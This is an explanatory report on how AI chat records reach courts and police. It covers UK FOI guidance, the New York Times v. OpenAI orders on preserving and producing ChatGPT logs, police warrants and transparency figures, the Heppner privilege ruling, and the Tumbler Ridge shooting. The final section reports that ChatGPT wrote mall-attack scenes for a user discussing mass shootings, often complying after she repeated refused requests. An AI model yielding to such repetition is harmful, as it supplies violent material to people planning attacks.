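The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, has since dealt with cases where records existed and cases where they did not. In December 2025 it rejected a complaint against the interior ministry, which had answered a request about its use of ChatGPT by saying it held no information. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025) concludes that this was true on the balance of probabilities. The Act gives access only to information an authority holds, so requesters normally cannot obtain a chat that left no record with the authority.

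In May 2026 the regulator ICO announced its guidance *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (ICO, 2026). Most of it concerns members of the public who use chatbots to write information requests, but it also covers officials' own chats. If staff use AI for work, the prompts and answers fall under the Freedom of Information Act. If the tool saves past conversations, the authority must search it when a request covers them. An authority can't withhold a chatbot's answer just because the answer is wrong, but it should explain its doubts to the requester.

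Early deletion would have kept Kyle's exchanges from the public, but the purpose of the law was disclosure. The guidance tells authorities to move official material out of the chatbot and into their own records systems, with appropriate retention periods, so an official conversation may outlast the copy in the chat app. Separate work and personal accounts would have been more useful to Kyle than deletion, because the department could then have answered the request without sorting his personal chats from his official ones.

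## The New York Times lawsuit: a court order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

Peter Kyle's department could release his chats because they still existed. Two months after the release, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves.

The order came in a copyright suit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper says the companies used millions of its articles without permission to build their AI systems. Other publishers and a proposed class of authors have also sued, and the federal court in Manhattan handles the cases together. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. District Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang manages discovery, the stage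 before trial when each side must give the other relevant evidence.

The publishers object both to how OpenAI trained ChatGPT and to its output. If ChatGPT reproduced a paywalled article for someone who hadn't paid, the log of that conversation would show it. So in May 2024 the publishers asked for chat logs related to their content.

### Why the publishers wanted deleted chats

The publishers suspected that OpenAI was deleting the logs most likely to help them. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats*, they argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would probably choose a temporary chat or delete the conversation afterwards.

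If so, the surviving logs would make copying look rarer than it was. If users deleted 5% of chats, and those chats contained article text ten times as often as the rest, the true rate of copying would be 45% higher than the rate in the surviving logs. Losing the deleted chats would not distort the estimate if they contained article text as often as the rest.

OpenAI objected that nothing in the court record justified such a broad order. Stein disagreed on 26 June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. A permissible inference is one a judge may reasonably draw, which is weaker than a finding that deleted chats contained more copying.

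### The preservation order

At a hearing on 22 January 2025, Wang had initially turned down the publishers' request to preserve everything, but asked whether OpenAI could separate the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. When the publishers renewed their request, the company still did not say whether it would set deleted chats aside without a court order.

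In an *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) then told the company to stop erasing output logs and to store separately any that it would normally have deleted. This applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI (2025) wrote to her the next day that the order would force it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. In a second *Order* on 16 May, Wang (2025) refused to reconsider but left the company free to ask again. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) explains that she thought it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate. At a hearing on 27 May, she tried to reassure users by saying that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay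 OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API use without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu.

The order did not affect Enterprise or ZDR customers, for different reasons. OpenAI stored Enterprise chats, and they were exempt only because Wang made clear on 27 May that she was excluding them. OpenAI kept no log of ZDR requests, so it had nothing to preserve. A legal hold overrides a provider's promise to delete, even after the user deletes a chat, as long as the provider still has a copy. If a provider stores some of a ZDR customer's text, for example because a classifier flagged it, a court could order the provider to keep that text too.

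Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that if OpenAI really cared about privacy, it wouldn't collect all this data in the first place. This is a little unfair, since ChatGPT users expect to find their old chats, but the criticism applies more strongly to logs that neither the user nor the provider needs.

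OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under terms negotiated with the publishers and approved by Wang on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. According to Maatman and colleagues, OpenAI also had to keep preserving data from certain accounts, identified by domain in an appendix.

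The data still in storage dates from April to September 2025. It starts a month before the order, probably because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat and so in mid-May still had some chats that users deleted in April. In October 2025 the company said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data, and that it would not give the Times any of this data "at this time".

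Press accounts leave some doubt about who has seen the preserved logs and what they contain. Ars Technica reported that the publishers had begun going through the logs by July and that the logs held only ChatGPT's answers, but Bloomberg Law described the order as also covering users' inputs. An American who deleted a sensitive chat that June therefore cannot be sure how much of it survives. Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, reported that the publishers were by then demanding that OpenAI retrieve and share potentially millions of deleted chats.

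### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In a separate dispute, the publishers sought chats that users had not deleted. OpenAI compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a little metadata, such as the date, can be searched. OpenAI (2025) told the court in a brief of 10 December that finding every mention of The New York Times would mean decompressing billions of chats. The two sides agreed to use a sample instead, then argued about its size.

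The publishers and their expert estimated that between one and six conversations in 100,000 were specifically relevant to their claims. Multiplying those rates by each proposed sample size gives the number of relevant chats it should contain:

| Sample size | Who proposed it | Relevant chats expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | Publishers, May 2025 | 14,000 to 84,000 |
| 120 million | Publishers, in a later motion | 1,200 to 7,200 |
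| 20 million | OpenAI, June 2025 | 200 to 1,200 |

Relevant chats are so rare that a sample of 20,000 would contain about one at best. If a sample of 20 million contained 200, chance would typically move that count up or down by about 14, or 7%. That is accurate enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced the publishers' work overall, but much less useful to a small newspaper that accounts for only five of the 200.

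The publishers eventually accepted a sample of 20 million conversations. In August 2025 they picked nearly that many from a list of metadata supplied by OpenAI, which began retrieving the text and removing identifiers. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the sample as random and dates it from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample contains no business or API data. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, it also leaves out deleted and temporary chats, so it can't be used to test the theory behind the preservation order.

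OpenAI had expected the parties to search the sample and hand over only what was relevant. On 14 October the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI instead proposed finding the relevant chats with keyword searches and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in a given article. Classifiers would sort the rest by type of use, and the publishers would see only the totals. Wang rejected this plan and ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample, in a decision the parties received on 10 November. On 3 December she declined to change the order, and the next day she extended it to the authors' lawyers.

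### Relevance and proportionality

American courts require evidence in discovery to be both relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. Wang found that all 20 million chats were relevant. Any chats that reproduced the publishers' work were relevant to infringement, and the rest were relevant to fair use because they showed what else people did with ChatGPT. Those other chats mattered partly because OpenAI had argued that most use of ChatGPT has nothing to do with news.

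On proportionality, Wang cited the removal of identifiers, the court's confidentiality rules and the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million. OpenAI replied that the reduction was "cold comfort" to people whose chats were in the sample. It relied on a 2010 case in which an appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations, because the lower court had not limited the disclosure to relevant ones. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, since the Times had successfully resisted handing over its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models, partly to protect its journalism.

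Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he could overturn them only for a clear error or a mistake of law, and he found neither. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that he saw no rule requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. He also distinguished the wiretap case because people on a tapped phone line do not know that anyone is recording them, whereas ChatGPT users had "voluntarily disclosed" their chats to OpenAI (quoted in Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, 2026).

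The ruling establishes that Wang's choice was lawful, but a different judge could have lawfully accepted OpenAI's plan. N-gram matching is good at finding copied sentences, and the publishers' estimate implies that at least 99.99% of the chats contain nothing specific to their claims. The plan was less likely to catch close paraphrases, which may share few exact phrases with the original. The publishers would also have had to rely on OpenAI's classifiers for everything else. They also argued that agreeing on searches could expose their lawyers' confidential preparation, but OpenAI answered that both sides had used such searches in the case for months.

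Stein's point about voluntary disclosure is a good reason to treat chats differently from secretly recorded calls. It is weaker evidence of what users expected, because a person who confides in a chatbot has not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read the conversation.

### Why removing names does not make a chat anonymous

OpenAI's software removes names, contact details, identifying numbers and other items such as passwords. The company said in sworn statements that it does not aim to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or confidential source code.

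Suppose a woman writes, "I'm Ann Reed and I run the only bakery in Port Ellery. My husband coaches the school rowing team. I've just been diagnosed with multiple sclerosis. How do I tell my staff?" Software can blank out her name and the town's, but anyone who lives there would still recognise her and learn about her illness. Many people run bakeries or coach rowing, but very few couples do both in a town with one bakery. Software can be trained to spot names and phone numbers by their form, whereas almost any fact can identify someone when combined with other facts.

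OpenAI's brief cites a well-known incident from 2006, when the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names and two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches.

The ChatGPT sample is harder to exploit than AOL's data, which was public and linked each person's searches together. The lawsuit sample consists of separate conversations. If OpenAI had 20 billion logs to draw from, a random sample of 20 million took one in a thousand. A typical user in the sample would then probably appear only once or twice, though one long conversation can still reveal a great deal.

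A court's protective order also binds the readers by limiting who may see evidence and what they may do with it. OpenAI said that the Times's outside lawyers in the case and their paid technical consultants could read the chats but not make them public. Wang's December order gave the authors' side access as well. The publishers had asked for the sample on a hard drive or in a dedicated private cloud, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied with the order, using access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

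Gizmodo's *The New York Times OpenAI Legal Fight Is Getting Mean* reports that the Times told reporters "No ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk" and stressed that OpenAI itself was anonymising the chats. The claim of no risk goes too far, because a lot of identifying detail can survive anonymisation. But the lawyers have little reason to work out who the baker is. A leak or a careless quotation in a public filing is a more realistic danger to her.

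### Users who tried to intervene

Users whose chats were affected were not parties to the lawsuit, but a few asked to intervene, or join it to protect their own interests. One of them, Aidan Hunt, said he occasionally gave ChatGPT "highly sensitive personal and commercial information". According to *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*, Hunt argued in June 2025 that the preservation order had created a nationwide surveillance programme, and that nobody had warned users that OpenAI was now keeping their deleted chats.

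Wang rejected his request, as she had already rejected another user's. Ars Technica later reported that the court consistently refused such requests because the users were not parties to the lawsuit. Hunt exaggerated in describing the order, which required a private company to store data for a lawsuit and gave no government agency access to it. His complaint about the lack of warning was reasonable, because users who knew about the order could at least have stopped entering private information into ChatGPT.

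This left OpenAI to argue for its users' privacy. The company had good reasons to, but it also wanted to keep possible evidence from its opponents, and a judge might discount its arguments for that reason. OpenAI reminded Stein of an earlier appeals decision, in a case involving the Times, that placed a heavy duty on the trial judge to protect people absent from the case. Wang considered the users' privacy and called the concern sincere. A court could appoint an independent lawyer to argue for the users without letting millions of them join the suit.

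### The case in late 2026

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over two more collections of chats, of 78 million and 10 million logs, after removing identifiers, in an order quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). With the original sample, these bring the total to 108 million. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the additional logs as "recently discovered". They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They are therefore more likely than later chats to contain the copying that the publishers are looking for.

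On 9 July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what a lawyer for the Daily News called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports two of the allegations: that OpenAI deleted chat logs, and that for two years it concealed tools that could search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for the publishers' work. If the second allegation is true, OpenAI might have been able to find the relevant chats much earlier, which would weaken its claim that it was protecting other people's chats. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and no ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

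The central question of fair use was also still open. Stein dismissed some of the Times's claims in August 2026, and OpenAI has asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026) reported in September that the US government supports the company. The publishers filed their opposition in October. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and that the court had yet to decide. OpenAI's last detailed statement about the deleted chats it still holds, from October 2025, gives no date for erasing them.

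## Police, prosecutors and AI chats: warrants, emergency requests and legal privilege

Police can send OpenAI a legal demand directly, whereas the publishers had to sue the company and argue for more than a year to get ChatGPT conversations. What police get depends on the kind of demand, under rules set out in OpenAI's government user data request policy, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

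### What each kind of demand obtains

The policy separates content from other account information, which OpenAI calls non-content. American investigators can get non-content information with a subpoena, a written demand that often needs no judge's approval. They need a search warrant to get content. A judge may issue one only on probable cause, a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

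| Demand to OpenAI's American company | What it can obtain |
|---|---|
| Subpoena | Non-content information |
| Court order short of a warrant | Non-content information |
| Search warrant or equivalent | Content and non-content information |
| Preservation request | Nothing yet; OpenAI keeps the data for 90 days, and for 90 more on request |
| Emergency request | Data that OpenAI believes is needed to prevent death or serious injury |

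A subpoena, order or warrant must identify the account unambiguously, list the categories of data and give a time period. A preservation request gives investigators time to meet those conditions. If a user deletes a chat and the police send OpenAI a preservation request 20 days later, before the company has erased the chat, OpenAI can keep the text until 200 days after the deletion while the police apply for a warrant.

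Non-content information can identify the person behind an anonymous account, and some agencies can demand it with an administrative subpoena, which they issue themselves without going to court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, reports that the immigration agency ICE sent nearly 500 of these subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter from 2018 to 2020. ICE withdrew some of its subpoenas after users went to court or companies objected.

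Users can object to a demand for their data only if they know about it. OpenAI notifies them before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids notice. If a court has ordered secrecy, the company notifies the user once the order expires, when the police already have the data. It may also withhold notice in exceptional cases, such as when a warning could put someone in danger or when a hacker controls the account.

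The procedure for foreign police depends on where the user lives. OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland and requires an order authorised by a judge under Irish law, even for non-content information. Police elsewhere in Europe normally have to send requests through their own government to the Irish authorities. For most other users, foreign police apply to OpenAI's American company, usually through a treaty or another agreement between governments. Either company may sometimes answer a foreign order directly if the order would bind a company in the requesting country and disclosure fits local law and human rights norms.

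The emergency exception lets OpenAI disclose data without legal process. The requesting official must describe the danger, explain why there is no time to get a warrant and show how the data would help. OpenAI then decides case by case whether to disclose the data, which the policy permits but does not require.

Anthropic's rules are similar, but the company urges agencies to ask the customer for data first. An investigator interested in an accounting firm's use of Claude, for example, would start with the firm. Anthropic is less explicit about warrants. In its report on government requests for late 2025, it gives a search warrant as an example of a demand for content but does not say it would refuse to provide content without one. xAI is vaguer still, asking for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

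### How many requests governments make

The table shows how many requests led to disclosure, out of those received.

| Type of request | OpenAI, July–Dec 2024 | OpenAI, July–Dec 2025 | OpenAI, Jan–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 43 of 57 (75%) | 146 of 224 (65%) | 620 received | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Content | 10 of 13 (77%) | 62 of 75 (83%) | 146 received | 2 of 2 |
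| Emergency | 1 of 1 | 1 of 10 | 28 received | None received |

The newest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which gives only the number of requests received. That number rose from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026. When Anthropic updated its transparency page on 23 July 2026, its latest published figures were still those for 2025.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from only 84 accounts, roughly one for every ten million people who used ChatGPT each week. The share of demands a company answers is a poor measure of how hard it resists, because the totals don't separate demands it fought from those that were badly drafted or concerned an account it could not find. OpenAI refused nine out of ten emergency requests, which could reflect either strict standards or weak requests.

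The counts also leave out most of the other ways a chat reaches the authorities. Police often find conversations on a suspect's phone. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which the suspect gave officers his passcode and they found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens. The counts also exclude civil demands, which OpenAI handles separately, and the reports OpenAI itself makes to the authorities. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for child exploitation cases, or about 160 for every government request it received.

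National security demands are even harder to count. Anthropic reports the number once a year, after a one-year delay, and only as a range. For 2024, it reported between 0 and 99.

TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a Washington Post review of public court files that found chatbot conversations in 12 civil and criminal cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, since much of what investigators collect never becomes public.

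### Why a company's policy is not the whole protection

OpenAI could change its policy at any time, so it matters whether American law also requires a warrant. That depends partly on the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute that limits when companies may disclose the communications they store. Its requirements range from a subpoena for some account records to a warrant for content.

Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots, with services such as email in mind. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Act still covers chatbots. For more than 20 years, courts have treated what passes between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end, and some have treated search terms as content. A prompt resembles a search term, and the model's answer is part of the same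 exchange.

This reading is persuasive, but a judge could reject it. Lawyers on a panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed with the conclusion but said the Act's old technical definitions might lead a court to a different one. They also noted that the Act has no rule excluding evidence that police obtain in breach of it. A defendant who wants to keep the chats out of a trial would therefore have to rely on the Constitution.

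The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a search for evidence usually requires a warrant. But under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In 1976 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips, and in 1979 to the telephone numbers a man had dialled. Taken literally, the doctrine would cover nearly everything people now store with technology companies.

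In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court ruled that getting seven days of these records was a search, even though a phone company held them. Location records reveal far more about a person's life than a list of phone numbers does, and people don't choose to share them in the ordinary sense, because a phone creates them whenever it is on. The Court called its ruling narrow and did not abolish the doctrine.

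The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June. Police had obtained two hours of data from Google's Location History, an optional service that logs a phone's position about every two minutes. The government argued that Okello Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some such choice, and that they do not give up their privacy by "doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

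### The argument over chats

EFF argues that police should need a warrant to read chatbot conversations because of what people reveal in them. It gives examples such as "how to get abortion pills" and "how to escape an abusive relationship", and says these deserve the protection that the Fourth Amendment already gives to letters and emails. If police could read chats freely, people would stop asking such questions. EFF would still let police obtain chats after a judge has seen evidence connecting a particular person's chats to a crime.

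The best argument against treating a chat like a letter is that the company is the recipient. An email provider carries a message to someone else, but a ChatGPT user sends text to OpenAI for its system to act on. OpenAI may also train on the text and warns users that staff may read it. Winston & Strawn (2025) noted that prosecutors could use the training to argue that users have no privacy in their chats. Some courts have been receptive to similar arguments about search engines. According to the lawyer William Fallon, Pennsylvania's highest court held shortly before *Chatrie* that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

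*Chatrie* weakens this reply considerably. Google also used Location History for its own purposes, to improve its apps, and the Court still treated the records as the user's. Kagan compared them to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own wherever a company stores them. The ACLU of Massachusetts points out that this comparison is dicta, meaning it was not needed to decide the case and does not bind other courts.

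It is still unclear what counts as sharing information. The opinion describes sharing in the normal sense as wanting a third party to "see or use" the information. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) treats this as a test of whether the company is an intended recipient or only a steward. A chatbot provider is a bit of both. But someone who asks about a rash wants an answer and doesn't want OpenAI's staff to learn about it, so EFF has the stronger argument for an ordinary chat. Its argument is weaker when the user lets an AI agent pass the text through several other companies' tools, a problem the Perkins Coie panel also raised.

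As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no federal ruling on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories. One reason may be that investigators have been getting warrants, so courts have had little occasion to decide whether warrants are required. The FBI, for example, used a warrant to get a known suspect's Grok prompts from xAI.

### The first known warrant for ChatGPT prompts

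Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, had spent a long time trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. While chatting online with an undercover agent, the suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the results. One of his prompts asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. The prompt was unrelated to the crime, but investigators could use it to find his account.

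In September 2025 the agency obtained a warrant that described the user by his prompts and ChatGPT's answers, and dated the Sherlock Holmes prompt to about 18 April. It required OpenAI to provide his name, login details, network addresses and session history for that month, as well as his payment data and other ChatGPT conversations. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025), published on 20 October, reports that a court in Maine had unsealed the warrant the week before. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, and the government later arrested a suspect.

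The prompt was about five months old by then, so OpenAI probably found it in the user's saved chats rather than in a 30-day log. Even if the suspect had deleted the chat, OpenAI might still have had it because of the preservation order in the Times lawsuit.

In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) judged the warrant properly limited. The agents already had evidence against one person and were looking for his name. The chatbot's answers were long, and a chatbot rarely produces the same long text twice, so the agents were unlikely to identify the wrong person.

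### Demands for everyone who typed a phrase

In a reverse search, police know of an act and ask a company to identify who did it, rather than requesting the records of a known suspect. Police have used reverse searches to find everyone who was near a crime scene, through a geofence warrant, or everyone who looked up an address before a fire there. The Maine warrant was a reverse search in form, because the agents did not know whose account they wanted, but it described one user. Pfefferkorn worries that later "reverse prompt warrants" will describe many users.

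Suppose someone dies of poisoning and police ask OpenAI for every account that asked ChatGPT about the poison that month. If one in a million of its 800 million users had done so, OpenAI would return 800 names. The killer might be among them, along with many novelists and worried parents. The innocent people on the list would have to rely on the police to recognize that their questions were harmless.

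Such demands can grow quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. A chatbot provider could similarly move conversations onto users' devices, but it would then lose its own ability to search them for misuse. Detecting misuse across sessions relies on the same kind of search that police would request.

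It is unclear how easily OpenAI could run such a search. In the copyright case, it stressed how hard its old chats were to search, yet it found the Sherlock Holmes account, presumably helped by knowing the date and the exact words. OpenAI's policy offers some protection because a demand must identify the accounts "unambiguously", but Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply that rule to a warrant that matches several users.

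*Chatrie* left open whether reverse searches are lawful. Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union got data on every phone within 150 metres and narrowed the list to three names. The Supreme Court held that this was a search but left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Another federal appeals court had ruled in 2024 that a geofence warrant was a "general" warrant, the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment forbids. Colorado's highest court, in a 2023 case discussed by Best Lawyers, required "scrupulous exactitude" in a warrant for search histories because searching online involves free expression.

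Laperruque and Ringrose describe several standards that courts might adopt. If police had to show probable cause to suspect everyone in the group, almost no reverse search would pass. At the hearing, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested a looser standard, which would require only that each person was probably a suspect or a witness. This makes some sense for a bank robbery, because people nearby may have seen the robber, but it works badly for prompts, because a stranger who typed the same question as a poisoner is not a witness to the crime. Searches by phrase may therefore be harder to justify than the earlier location searches.

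EFF wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk demands in court, warn users in advance and publish the number of demands, with bulk orders counted separately. OpenAI already gives notice in most cases and publishes totals, but it does not count bulk orders separately, so the public could not tell from the figures if the company received its first broad reverse prompt warrant this year.

### United States v. Heppner

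Legal privilege can stop the police from using a text even if they obtained it with a warrant. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, tried to rely on privilege after FBI agents searched his home in November 2025 and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. Heppner knew that he was the target of an investigation when he used Claude to work out what he might argue in his defence. He later shared the results with his lawyers.

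The government got the chats from Heppner's home, not from Anthropic. The case therefore doesn't add to Anthropic's count of government requests, and a shorter retention period at the company would have made no difference to him.

Heppner claimed two protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for a legal case, mainly to keep opponents from seeing how a lawyer is thinking. In *United States v. Heppner*, District Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected both claims in what he believed was the first American decision on the question.

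Rakoff found that the claim of attorney-client privilege failed because Claude is not a lawyer, and that this was enough to defeat it. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice was a closer question. Heppner said he had meant to talk to his lawyers, but they had not told him to use Claude, and Claude says it does not give legal advice. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

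The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own. His lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them, so reading them would not reveal the lawyers' thinking.

Rakoff's point about lawyers is hard to dispute under existing law, but his point about confidentiality goes much further than the case required. People email their lawyers through many online services that reserve the right to give data to the authorities. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the decision flawed and ask what it would mean for a defendant who needs an AI translator to talk to a lawyer. The ruling may be narrower than that, because Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an expert working for a lawyer can.

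The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions he left open, including a lawyer's own use of AI and the use of tools not open to the public. A business contract that forbids training, or a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, would remove part of the reasoning about confidentiality, but Claude would still not be a lawyer.

On 10 February 2026, the same day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Detroit issued a more protective ruling in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where a woman suing without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* quotes the judge's view that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so her work kept its protection because she had not disclosed it to an opponent. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) reports that a third court also ruled in favor of protection, in *Morgan v. V2X*.

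The rulings conflict less than they seem to. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) explains that the Detroit judge ruled only on work product, not on whether attorney-client privilege could cover a chat. Sharing a text with any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, but the plaintiff in *Warner* would have lost work product protection only by disclosing the text to an adversary. The main disagreement is over whether work product protection covers people who prepare a case without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff would deny it to them, and he openly disagreed with an earlier decision from his own district that had granted it.

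### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while the company was fighting the order to keep deleted chats. He thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Such a rule would have helped OpenAI in its lawsuit, but the idea is worth considering on its merits because people tell chatbots things they would once have told only a professional.

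The law professor Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes, opposes a privilege for AI chats. He argues that existing privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship" with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them. Claude is not a licensed professional. One could reply that privilege exists mainly so that people will speak frankly, as they already do to chatbots. But if they do so without a privilege, the law has less reason to create one.

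A privilege for all AI conversations could keep important evidence out of court, such as a suspect's questions about smashing windscreens, even after a judge had approved a warrant for it. A narrower rule could protect people who use AI to prepare for a legal case, whether or not a lawyer told them to. It would cover Heppner's defence notes and matter most to people who cannot afford a lawyer. After *Heppner*, a defendant with a lawyer may be able to gain protection if the lawyer tells him to use Claude, but someone who uses Claude because he has no lawyer cannot get that instruction.

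## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: when a provider should report what it has read

A provider can report a chat to the police without waiting for a warrant or an emergency request. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a Canadian teenager's conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account but decided not to tell the police. Eight months later the teenager killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in northern British Columbia.

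### From the flag to the attack

Jesse Van Rootselaar discussed mass murder with ChatGPT for well over a year. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mass Murderer’s Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed*, reports that in December 2024 she wrote that she wanted to carry out a "historical shooting". In May 2025 ChatGPT wrote her scenes of an attack on a shopping mall. It often refused such requests at first, but she could often get an answer by repeating them.

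O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. After the automated flag in June 2025, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned the account but made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had debated calling the police and some had wanted to.

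After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users failed to connect to her. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, wounded 27 other people and killed herself. In April Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Daily Hive's *B.C. wants to sue OpenAI in aftermath of Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

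### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued in March (Associated Press, 2026), and more families followed in April. On 2 September, 30 people who had been at the school filed complaints in a federal court in San Francisco. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these complaints, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit in the same court on 21 September.

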